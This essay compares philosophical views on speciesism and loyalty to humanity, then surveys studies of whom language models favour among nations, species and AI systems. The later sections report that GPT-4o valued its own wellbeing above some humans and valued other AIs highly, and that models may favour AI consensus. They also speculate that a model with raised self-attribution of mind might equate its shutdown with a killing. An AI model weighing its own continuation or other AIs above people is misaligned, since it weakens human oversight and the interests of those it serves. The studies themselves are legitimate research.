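Another way to include impaired humans is to base status on the abilities that members of a species typically have. Caviola and colleagues attribute this view to the philosophers Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon. It gives all humans the same status, but makes each person's status depend on other people's minds. If a virus left most babies severely impaired, then after some generations the typical human would be unable to reason. An impaired child would then lose her high status although nothing about her had changed, and so would a neighbour who could still reason.

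Raffael Fasel, a legal scholar at Cambridge, avoids this difficulty by proposing a legal rule rather than a theory of moral worth. His 2024 book contrasts two ways of awarding basic rights, which he finds in a debate between two French Enlightenment philosophers. Sutherland (2026), reviewing the book, describes one as equal protection for everyone in a group and the other as rights that depend on individual traits. Giving rights to all humans and nobody else protects impaired people but excludes animals with similar interests, while testing each individual's mind may include those animals but exclude the impaired people.

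In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2025) proposes giving rights to whole species. If chimpanzees as a species qualified for a right to life, every chimpanzee would have it, just as every human does. Legislators would choose species based on merit, meaning what science shows about their capacities, and on political feasibility. Fasel describes this as a practical solution.

*In defence of sentient rights* (Cochrane, 2026) argues that species is as irrelevant to rights as eye colour. Cochrane would give basic rights to every being that can have good or bad experiences, because only such a being has a stake in how its life goes. A machine that detected its surroundings but did not mind what happened to itself would have no such rights, however intelligent it was.

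The two disagree about three things:

- **Humans losing to animals.** Fasel objects that animals' interests could sometimes outweigh humans'. Cochrane thinks this is right, and notes that laws against bear-baiting and killing endangered species already restrict what humans may do. But a harder case remains. Fasel, in *More Equal Than Others*, a blog post with the same title as his book, says Cochrane's theory would put the life of an animal with a very complex mind before that of a human with a simpler one.
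- **Humans who feel nothing.** Cochrane denies basic rights to people who have permanently lost all consciousness. He argues that there are very few of them, since many people in comas will recover or still have some awareness. Their families' interests would also limit what others could do to them.
- **Degrees of feeling.** Fasel doubts that sentience can support equal rights, because some beings seem to feel more than others. He compares it to a dimmer switch, which makes a light brighter or fainter. Cochrane replies that even a dim light is either on or off. What matters, he thinks, is whether a being has experiences at all. If sentience does come in degrees, the law could set a threshold and treat everyone above it equally.

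Cochrane's reply about degrees is convincing on status. But he also accepts that a gorilla may have a stronger interest in living than a goldfish, so the gorilla's interest could outweigh the goldfish's when they conflict, even if the two animals have equal status. The same could apply to a human and a gorilla.

He also objects that taking political feasibility into account would help popular animals such as chimpanzees and elephants before chickens and pigs, who suffer far more at human hands. Fasel shares the worry, but answers that his approach could also protect octopuses, which are very unlike us, because they have complex interests and few humans would lose much by granting them rights. Chickens remain a problem for his approach because billions of people eat them.

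The two proposals might look similar in court. Cochrane expects judges to use an agreed list of sentient groups instead of testing each animal, and Fasel remarks that Cochrane would in effect be adopting Fasel's approach if he simply stipulated that sentience has no degrees. They still disagree about what justifies the list. Fasel's proposal seems more promising for winning over people who fear that animal rights would weaken human rights. But it doesn't explain which capacities should count as merit, so it needs Cochrane's theory or another one to explain why anyone deserves rights.

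### Williams and the benevolent extraterrestrials

All these views hold that some feature gives a being its status. Williams, in "The Human Prejudice", thinks no such feature could settle the matter. He argues that the universe has no point of view from which humans rank above or below insects. Humans simply matter more to us, and he thinks we need no further reason to favour them. Someone who values reason or sentience instead must explain why those matter. If they matter because we care about them, the same can be said of being human. If they are supposed to be simply better, Williams suspects a leftover belief that the universe is on our side. Grau (2016) defends Williams's argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

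The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* object that suffering is a reasonable starting point for ethics and being human is not, because suffering is bad in itself but being human isn't good in itself. This objection doesn't require imagining the point of view of the cosmos, since a human who says that animals' pain counts equally is also speaking from a human point of view.

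Williams also argues that favouring humans differs from racism. Racists have usually defended themselves with false claims, for example about intelligence, while "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who defends duties to enhanced humans, replies that racists could also favour their own race without giving reasons. This seems right, and Williams himself grants that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. Williams adds that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, which animals never will. But Atlans would, so this second difference doesn't apply to intelligent outsiders.

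Williams's other target is the ideal observer, an imagined being who takes on everyone's suffering equally and whose judgement is supposed to show what is right. He thinks such a being would find the suffering so horrible that it would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu answer that the observer would share everyone's happiness too. Grau replies that no sane person could bear so much suffering, whatever pleasure came with it. Grau may be right, but an impartial judge doesn't have to feel everything she weighs. A doctor can decide which patient needs the operating theatre more without feeling either patient's pain.

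Williams then imagines extraterrestrials, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. According to Grau, the version Williams treats as the difficult one is where they would painlessly remove only our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asks which side we are on, and doubts that people who reject the human prejudice could justify resisting. In his view, we may resist out of loyalty to our species, as a people might defend its culture against outsiders who want to absorb it.

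The case depends on the extraterrestrials being good. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post by a group that defends animal experiments, asks the same question about a malevolent species that attacks Earth. An impartial person would resist those invaders too, because they are doing wrong, so the example doesn't show that anyone needs loyalty to a species.

Singer answers Williams that one should be on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but he would accept removal if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest even if morality were against them. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether resistance could be morally justified. Savulescu also accepts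 that cleverer beings have more of a right to live, and that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

One can be impartial without accepting Savulescu's view about cleverness. Under equal consideration, the extraterrestrials get no extra weight for their superior minds unless those minds also give them more to lose. An impartial person could also oppose being remade without consent, since people have a strong interest in running their own lives, and could doubt that any visitor knows enough to justify removing us. These replies cover almost every realistic case, but if we stipulate that removing humanity is best overall for everyone affected, Singer has to accept a conclusion that many people find monstrous.

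One difficulty with Williams's position is that it permits loyalty without saying how much. Grau argues only that being human can matter morally, and leaves aside when and by how much. Williams himself thought we should extend our sympathy to animals. Similarly, Chappell, in *What animal rights advocates get wrong*, defends animals' inherent value by appealing to love and attention rather than to the comparison with racism.

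### The comparison with nations as an argument

Williams compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to a people in order to defend it. A critic of both kinds of loyalty can use the same comparison:

1. Favouring compatriots merely because of their nationality is unjustified.
2. Species membership stands to intelligent beings as nationality stands to humans.
3. Therefore, favouring humans merely because of their species is unjustified.

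The word "merely" makes the first premise easier to accept. Defenders of national partiality usually appeal to something that goes with nationality, such as shared institutions, a valuable relationship or an assigned responsibility, so many of them could agree that nationality alone does not justify favouring compatriots. The second premise then depends on whether anything similar goes with being human.

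The argument from shared institutions does not carry over from nations to species. A Finn and a Peruvian pay taxes to different states, and no government rules all humans. Humans cooperate to some extent across the world through trade and treaties, but intelligent Atlans could take part in that too. If Atlans settled in Helsinki and paid taxes there, an argument from reciprocity would give them a stronger claim on Finland than humans in Lima have. On these grounds, partiality towards one's species is harder to defend than partiality towards one's nation.

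Miller's defence, which rests on people's belief that they belong together, applies a little better to humanity. Some people identify strongly with all humanity, and many more might if another species visited Earth. But Miller also requires a shared history and a capacity to act as a group, both of which humanity has only to a limited extent.

People can also acquire a new nationality, as a Peruvian does by becoming a Finn, but an Atlan who moves to Helsinki cannot become biologically human. In this respect, species resembles race more than nationality. Jaquet's objection to merely biological distinctions therefore applies to species but not to citizenship, so someone could reject speciesism and still put compatriots first.

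Grau could reply that Williams is using "human" in its ordinary sense. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon. He says we would hardly care, and concludes that species can't be what matters. Grau answers that we would still call them human, because the ordinary sense of the word is not the biologist's. This is plausible, but the more "human" means "one of us", the harder it is to exclude an Atlan who grew up next door. The idea then looks more like nationality, and gives humans less reason to put members of their own biological species first.

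Favouring humans may still be easier to defend than favouring compatriots, because most animals differ from humans in mental ability far more than foreigners differ from compatriots. This difference can justify saving a human before a hen if the human loses more by dying. But it cannot justify favouring humans over equally intelligent beings, the only ones the second premise is about.

Shared needs are a better reason for favouring humans. Humans know what hurts other humans, what they can eat and how to treat their diseases, and an Atlan doctor might not. This justifies a division of labour like Goodin's, in which each species mainly looks after its own. But it gives no reason to value an Atlan's life less, and the justification would no longer hold once human doctors had learned Atlan medicine.

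A threat to survival matters more for a species than for a nation. If Finland ceased to exist as a state, Finns could live elsewhere, but if humanity died out, there would be no human life anywhere. An impartial person can count that as an enormous loss, but she must count the extinction of the Atlans in the same way. Also, only some conflicts threaten a species' survival, so such a threat cannot justify putting one human before one Atlan when humanity is not in danger.

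The comparison is therefore imperfect, but a critic can still use it, because most of the differences make species partiality harder to justify than national partiality, at least between beings of equal intelligence. If nationality cannot justify extra weight even when people share institutions and a history, species is even less likely to, unless shared needs or the danger of extinction make up the difference.

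### The same comparison in reverse

Someone who approves of national partiality can keep the second premise and replace the first, arguing that favouring compatriots is justified, that species is to intelligent beings as nationality is to humans, and that favouring humans is therefore justified too. Williams uses the comparison in essentially this way. The two arguments differ only in their first premise, so logic alone can't tell us which to prefer. Grau thinks such disputes may come down to a difference in moral sensibility that argument will never fully remove.

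The reversed argument is weaker than it looks, however, because it needs a closer match between species and nation. The tax inspector who puts Finns first because they paid for her schooling has given no reason to put humans first. Only someone who thinks that belonging to the same people is enough to justify favouring them can easily extend her reasoning from nation to species. Anyone who does so must also accept that Atlans may put Atlans first, just as Peruvians may put Peruvians first.

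Most defenders of national partiality forbid violating foreigners' basic rights to benefit compatriots. If the comparison holds, humans may not violate the basic rights of Atlans either. The comparison could support rescuing a human before an Atlan, but not enslaving an Atlan or experimenting on her.

People who reject nationalism in the name of humanity face a different problem. Nussbaum bases respect on the ability to reason and make moral choices. An intelligent Atlan has both abilities, so on this basis it deserves respect too. Someone who says that borders are arbitrary but that humans still come first needs a reason that applies to species and not to nations. Being born human can't be that reason, because it is as much an accident as being born in a particular country. The possibility of extinction is one candidate.

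### Humans and Atlans who need the same medicine

Suppose that a peaceful species, the Atlans, has settled on an uninhabited island. They are as intelligent as humans and have equally long lives ahead of them. A fatal disease infects 2,000 humans and 2,000 Atlans. A mineral that nobody owns could provide 2,000 doses of the only medicine, and a human official has to distribute them. Neither species is in danger of extinction.

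In one version of the case, everybody needs one dose, so any division of the doses saves 2,000 lives. In another, each human needs two doses and each Atlan needs one. The official can then save 1,000 humans, 2,000 Atlans or some mixture. The philosophers did not discuss this case, so the table shows what their views seem to imply.

| View | Everybody needs one dose | Humans need two doses |
|---|---|---|
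| Singer's equal consideration | Draw lots | Save the 2,000 Atlans |
| Kagan's modal personism | No reason to prefer humans | No reason to prefer humans |
| Status from typical abilities | No reason to prefer humans | No reason to prefer humans |
| Cochrane's sentient rights | Equal chances | Equal chances, or save the Atlans |
| Fasel's rights by species | Equal rights, if the law recognises Atlans | The same |
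| Williams's loyalty to humanity | May save humans | Depends on how much loyalty counts |
| Species-relativism | Save humans | Depends on the extra weight for humans |
| Species-absolutism | Save humans | Depends on the extra weight for humans |

Savulescu's view would lead to the same choice as Singer's here because the two species are equally intelligent. If the Atlans were much cleverer, Savulescu's view would favour them even when every patient needed one dose each. Jaquet's argument also gives the official no reason to prefer humans, since the patients differ only in their bodies.

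When humans need two doses, the official would save the humans only if she gave each human life more than twice the weight of an Atlan's. Applying the average weight of 1.67 that the Gallup survey implied for compatriots would not be enough. Giving everyone an equal chance would save about 667 of each species, or roughly 1,333 lives. That is fewer than the 2,000 she could save by choosing only Atlans, but an equal chance treats every patient's right to life alike.

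Fasel's proposal is the hardest to apply. Atlans would easily qualify for rights by merit, but the political feasibility of granting them might be low because humans who wanted the medicine would have a strong motive to refuse. Fasel also allows that a legal system could give human interests priority, at least temporarily. His *Robot Rights without Human Frights* makes a related proposal for intelligent machines and argues that basing robots' rights on their individual characteristics is the main threat to human status.

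If an Atlan official were in charge, the relativist's answer would reverse but the absolutist's would not. If neither species controlled the mineral, relativists on each side could claim all of it and would have to admit that the other side was behaving properly. They might agree to split it to avoid a fight, but the agreement would not reflect a shared view of what is fair.

Now suppose the Atlans had already mined the mineral and made the medicine. Humans could ask for half of it or offer to buy some. Taking it by force would kill Atlans who had done nothing wrong, and the limited loyalty that Miller defends would not permit this. Williams's story does not justify it either, because his humans are resisting an intrusion, while here the humans would be the invaders. The unlimited patriotism that MacIntyre describes, extended to a whole species, could require humans to fight for the medicine.

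## Whom language models favour when they are tested

Researchers now give language models many of the choices they give people, including which of two groups to save, but the models' answers are harder to interpret. A Finn who saves another Finn may believe that Finns matter more, or that she owes her compatriots something extra. A language model has no compatriots and belongs to no species, so a special duty could explain its choices only if the model favours its developer, its user or other AI systems.

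### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models by asking them to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a kayak or saving a child from a terminal illness. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders, because some models tend to pick a particular letter. They then turned the answers into exchange rates in three steps.

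1. They gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. They fitted a curve to outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as saving 10, 100 or 1,000 people in one country. The utility of *N* lives is *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country.
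3. They calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another.

Suppose a model chooses to save ten Peruvians over ten Finns in 84% of trials (all the figures in this example are invented). If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the variances add up to 1, and the square root of that is also 1. Since Φ(1) is 0.84, the utility of saving the Peruvians must be 1 higher. Now suppose the utility of saving *N* people is 0.5 × ln(*N*) for Finns and 0.5 × ln(*N*) + 1 for Peruvians. Saving ten Peruvians then has a utility of 2.15, and it takes 74 Finns to reach the same utility. The exchange rate is 7.4 Finnish lives to one Peruvian life.

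This rate depends heavily on *a*, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. In the table, only *a* varies, and the preference for Peruvians stays at 84%.

| Response to numbers (*a*) | Finnish lives equal to one Peruvian life |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 |

A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one nation, or that it favours that nation moderately and its choices depend little on how many people are saved. A model that treated both nations alike would have a rate of 1 whatever the value of *a*. The rate is thus better evidence of which nation a model favours than of how strongly the model favours it.

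### What GPT-4o's choices implied

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which the American company OpenAI released in 2024, ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

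GPT-4o, an American model, ranked Americans lowest of these four nationalities, so it was not favouring its developer's country. Concern for the poor cannot fully explain the ranking, because Japan is a rich country. People in the 25-nation money experiment were also least generous to Americans and Chinese people, so GPT-4o may have learned its ranking partly from whom people prefer to help. The comparison is imperfect, because people in that experiment shared money rather than choosing between lives as GPT-4o did.

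The wording of the question may also have influenced the ranking. The researchers described the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model would prefer. A model might take news that 1,000 people in Pakistan had survived a terminal illness as a sign that Pakistani hospitals had improved, which would benefit many other people too. Critics reran the experiment with a reworded question and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. One of the researchers replied that letting the models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

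### Whether the rates survive a change of task

People rarely ask a model to choose between two lists of lives without context, but such a choice may come up when they ask it to write something. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task changes the choice. They gave five models the same pairs of outcomes in five contexts: a plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

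The 50 outcomes covered human lives in seven regions of the world, money, animals, the power of AI systems, world events and the model's own survival. Their overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Preventing a nuclear war, for example, still ranks above receiving $100 when the model is writing a school essay. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

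The researchers also calculated the ratio of two outcomes' utilities in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. A model that valued one outcome twice as much as another in one context might therefore value it about five times as much in a different context.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in relative value |
|---|---|---|
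| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 times |

The models' rankings varied most between contexts in the domain of human life, measured by averaging each model's lowest correlation between two contexts. Qwen's rankings of these outcomes correlated at only 0.42 between its two most different contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none when it was writing a news article.

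The figure of 2.47 may not apply to lives, because it covers all kinds of outcomes and compares utilities directly instead of counting how many lives in one country equal one in another. Some of the shift is also noise, since the largest of five imperfect measurements will exceed the smallest even if nothing real has changed. If the same factor did apply to lives, it could turn a rate of 10 into about 4 or 25, which is still far from equal treatment, but it could also lower a rate of 1.5 to about 0.6, which would reverse the preference.

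A related test gave the researchers better evidence that context matters more than noise. The models compared 15 countries on traits such as having cooler people or being more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the answers in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing how much randomness the model used did so in 5%.

On the subjective traits in that test, the French model Mistral, the Chinese model Qwen and the American model Claude all favoured countries of the Global South. But compared with its own average, each of the five models shifted towards richer Northern countries when it answered the plain question and towards Southern ones when it wrote a video script. The plain question is therefore not a neutral measure of a model's preferences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether context changed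 a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expected.

### The price of an hour in different countries

A newer set of models favours richer regions when asked about the value of a user's time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. It varied the user's country and the payment, from $1 to $25, and estimated the amount at which each model switched from advising the user to refuse to advising them to accept.

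On average, the five models set a price of $12.20 for a European's hour and $7.50 for an African's. All five set the highest price for Europeans, and all but Mistral Large 3 set the lowest for Africans. The relative gap was widest for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which set prices of $6.30 for Europeans and $1.10 for Africans. These rankings are roughly the reverse of GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country, which placed Pakistan above the United States.

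The two rankings do not necessarily conflict, because the price of an hour depends on wages. Average income explained over 80% of the differences between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unequal payments can even be impartial. Cappelen and colleagues assumed logarithmic utility for gifts of money, which means that a dollar benefits a person ten times as much if she has a tenth of the income. Under that assumption, payments in proportion to income benefit everybody equally. But an assistant that negotiated this way would leave its African users with fewer dollars, and a rich Kenyan would get far less than her time was worth.

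Some models' answers also changed greatly with the wording. Mistral Large 3 set average prices between $9 and $18 across the continents under two versions of the question, but $25 for all 193 countries under the third.

### Models and their home countries

The clearest cases of a model favouring its own country involve the language of the question. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how strongly 14 models favoured China and France when prompted in English, French and Chinese. On a scale where zero is neutral, the Chinese model Qwen scored +2.91 for China even in English. The French model Mistral favoured France when prompted in French, and no other model scored above +0.57 for France in any language. But Baichuan, also Chinese, became slightly less favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, so prompting a model in its home language does not always increase its favouritism.

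The paper attributes this bias to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model trained on a vast amount of text into an assistant. If that is right, national favouritism depends partly on developers' choices, not only on what people write online. GPT-4o's low ranking of Americans would also be less surprising, because post-training need not favour the developer's country.

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested whether models favour sources in particular languages when sources contradict each other. It found some evidence that Chinese models favour sources in Chinese and Western models favour sources in English. But both groups tended to favour Chinese and disfavour Russian, so a model's origin explains only part of the pattern. The paper measured trust in sources, which is different from concern for the people who speak the language.

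The language of the question can change moral and political answers too. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 models judged the same dilemmas differently across six languages, although their reasoning was largely similar. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the order of two models on an ideological scale reversed in 40% to 50% of comparisons when the test was not in English. Some of these reversals involved models with almost equal scores, which could swap places by chance.

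Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages. The outcomes they tested ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so the correlation could be high even if the ranking of nationalities changed from one language to another. A test of national favouritism therefore needs to compare that ranking alone across languages.

### Humans and animals

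Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models three tests that psychologists had used on people. On one of them, the Speciesism Scale, where 7 is the most speciesist answer, Americans had averaged about 3.6. All seven models scored lower, from 1.8 (DeepSeek-R1) to 3.3 (Llama 4 Maverick).

In the dilemma with two sinking boats, however, the models put humans first even more consistently than adults did. They nearly always saved one human, even when the other boat held 100 dogs or pigs. Children had been far more willing to save the animals.

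The third test used the dilemma about a human and a chimpanzee who need the same medicine. The researchers asked each question 50 times.

| Comparison | The models' choices |
|---|---|
| Equally capable, both at a low level | All seven: equally right to save either |
| Equally capable, both at a high level | All seven: equally right to save either |
| Human more capable | Six saved the human; Llama 4 Maverick had no preference |
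| Chimpanzee more capable | Five saved the chimpanzee; Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick had no preference |

Most people had saved the human in all four cases. The models' answers fit moral anthropocentrism without speciesism, the view that humans come first because of their minds rather than their species. This view could also explain why the models saved one human before 100 dogs, but only if a dog's life counts for less than a hundredth of a human's. Nearly all the models also strongly preferred to save the more capable of two humans, so they were less speciesist than people but not more egalitarian.

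Jotautaitė and colleagues treat this interpretation as tentative. The questions drew attention to mental capacity, and the models might have given an irrelevant trait as much weight if the questions had emphasised it instead. The models had probably also seen the psychological tests in their training data and may have learned which answers look ethical. That could explain their low ratings on the scale and their perfectly neutral answers about equally capable individuals.

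The models showed much less concern for animals in other tasks. The researchers asked 17 models to judge 1,003 statements, such as one praising a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned fur (49%) more often than meat (28%), as many people in Western countries do. In a separate task, four models were asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals. They refused in 95% of cases involving cats, dogs or dolphins, but continued without objecting in 59% of cases involving pigs, cows or chickens. Like people, the models seem to disapprove of speciesism in general more than of particular common practices.

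### Models that claim to be conscious

If models rank individuals by their minds, their beliefs about who has a mind could affect whom they favour. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, changed these beliefs in three small models. The researchers calculated the difference between the models' internal activity when affirming that they were conscious and when denying it. Adding this difference, a "consciousness vector", to the models' activity while they answered questions made them much more likely to claim consciousness.

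In a separate condition, the researchers removed the internal signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They did this to estimate the effects of safety training, which teaches models to deny being conscious. In all conditions, the models rated from 0 to 10 how much of a mind various things have.

| Thing rated | Unmodified models | Refusal signal removed | Consciousness vector added | People |
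|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Other technology | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Natural things such as the ocean | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Humans | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | – |

The models' answers to 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom also became more like those of Americans. For example, the unmodified models' answers leaned strongly against belief in life after death, while the altered models' answers leaned towards it almost as much as people's did.

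The paper's title describes this as restoring human beliefs, which is misleading for beliefs about minds. The unmodified models closely matched people on chatbots, technology and natural things, and underrated only animals. With the vector added, they rated chatbots more than four points higher than people did and barely distinguished them from animals. Kim and colleagues suggest this may show an "AI-centric bias", because the ratings rose furthest above human levels for things that resemble the model. But the ratings of natural things such as the ocean rose slightly further than those of chatbots, so the vector may instead make the models attribute minds to everything.

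The altered models also rated their own minds about as highly as human minds. A model that weighed lives by mental capacity might then treat shutting down an AI as comparable to killing a person. Kim and colleagues did not test this, since they never asked the models whom to save.

### Models and other AI systems

Some evidence suggests that models favour AI. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. These results come from forced choices, as the ranking of nationalities does, and have the same weaknesses.

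Laurito and colleagues reported that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. This could reflect loyalty to AI or a taste for a familiar style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed their data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text over other models' text, but both explanations remain possible.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models were most inclined to favour their own group when it consisted of other AIs that agreed on an answer, but they did not discount a consensus among humans. This resembles the finding that people mostly favour insiders without setting out to harm outsiders. But as in the human cooperation games, trust can look like favouritism, since a model may go along with other AIs because it expects them to be right. The paper notes that a language model has no reputation to protect and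 no group to belong to, so the usual explanations for this bias in people do not apply.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models recommend AI too readily and overestimate salaries in AI jobs. An AI-related job title raised the estimated salary even when every other detail stayed the same. The models could have learned this enthusiasm for the technology from optimistic articles, and it does not show that they give AI systems any moral weight.

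### A value or a reply to a prompt

The strongest evidence that forced choices measure something like values is that the answers are consistent with one another. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted utilities also predicted choices outside the data used to fit them. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

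Consistent answers can still come from a habit of replying in a certain way. A student who always gives the answers her teacher wants will rarely contradict herself, but she will give a different teacher different answers. The shifts between contexts fit this explanation but do not prove it, because people's real values also lead to different choices in different settings.

Forcing an answer also hides whether a model regards two lives as equally valuable or has no view about them, because it would give the same answers either way. The researchers present each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that always picks "A" chooses each outcome half the time. They assume this means the model is indifferent, which makes the utilities fit better. The chimpanzee dilemmas avoid part of this problem by including "equally right" as an option.

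Training can also change the answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of simulated American citizens, and its agreement with them rose from 73% to 91%. An exchange rate therefore describes one version of a model, and developers could reduce a bias they found. The change doesn't settle whether the model has values, since people's values can change too.

None of these studies gave a model real money or medicine to allocate. Enke and colleagues could compare people's hypothetical splits of money with real ones, but nobody has shown that a model's exchange rates predict how it would advise a hospital or an aid agency. A better test would place the same decision in many realistic tasks, changing only the nationality or species of those affected, to see whether the model favoured the same group each time. Such a pattern would affect patients in the same way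 whether or not researchers called it a value.

Most of the models in the best-known studies are also out of date. Their developers have replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the small models that Kim and colleagues used date from 2024. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that no model since GPT-4 has led its capability index for much more than three months. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, now applies the exchange-rate method to GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and other recent models.

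More capable models will not necessarily give steadier answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent when they answered plain questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, was the most sensitive to context, and the small Llama model was the least.

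## Whether an AI system should be loyal to humanity or impartial among all beings

Elon Musk says he helped to found OpenAI because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a speciesist. He told the story in court in late April 2026, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* quotes Musk as saying that Page called him "a speciesist for being pro-human". *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost the case in May, but the verdict did not concern this quarrel.

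The testimony gives only Musk's side. The New York Times published a milder account, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* In that version, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than any human) would probably kill everybody if developers built it now.

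Musk's fear does not make him a speciesist, because someone who gave equal weight to equal interests would also object to killing eight billion people who want to live. Page's reported view is not impartial, because letting the best intelligence win gives little weight to weaker beings' interests. It is closer to Savulescu's view that cleverer beings have more of a right to live. Musk and Page would disagree about speciesism only if the machines they were discussing had as much at stake as humans and Musk still put humans first.

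### Three designs

A human-serving system does what people ask, or what is good for them, and protects other beings only as far as people want it to. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay, defends this design by treating AI as a tool, like a beaver's dam or a stone axe. It argues that people feel obligations to intelligent beings because all those they evolved alongside had needs of their own, but that engineers could build an AI that wants only to help. Such an AI would be like the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants diners to eat it, and would turn down rights if people offered them.

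The essay offers this as practical advice for human survival and does not claim to settle what people owe to machines. If an AI could suffer, it is hard to see why being built by engineers would make its suffering matter less. The essay would give moral weight to a human mind copied into a computer, so it does not exclude minds merely for running on silicon.

An AI can serve humans and still care about other things. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI that supports "human and ecological flourishing" and lets users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. Under this approach, a vegetarian's assistant might take hens into account even if a farmer's did not.

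In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system would predict what humanity would wish for if everyone understood more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were", then act on the wishes that converged. Nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge, or whether they could do so in more than one way. According to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, but no replacement has won wide acceptance.

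An impartial system would give equal weight to the equal interests of all sentient beings, including animals, extraterrestrials and any machines that could feel.

Suppose that a farmer asks for a cheaper hen house, and the cheapest design would make the hens suffer more. The three systems might respond like this:

| Design | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Human-serving | Draws the cheapest design, unless the law or other people's wishes forbid it |
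| Extrapolated volition | Depends on what people would want if they fully understood how hens feel |
| Impartial | Weighs the hens' suffering against the savings, and probably suggests a different design |

A person can want AI to serve humans without believing that humans are worth more. Species-relativism, the view that every being should favour its own kind, gives an AI no reason to put humans first and presumably implies that it should favour other AIs. Species-absolutism implies that an AI should favour humans, but the Atlan experiments suggest that only a minority of people hold that view.

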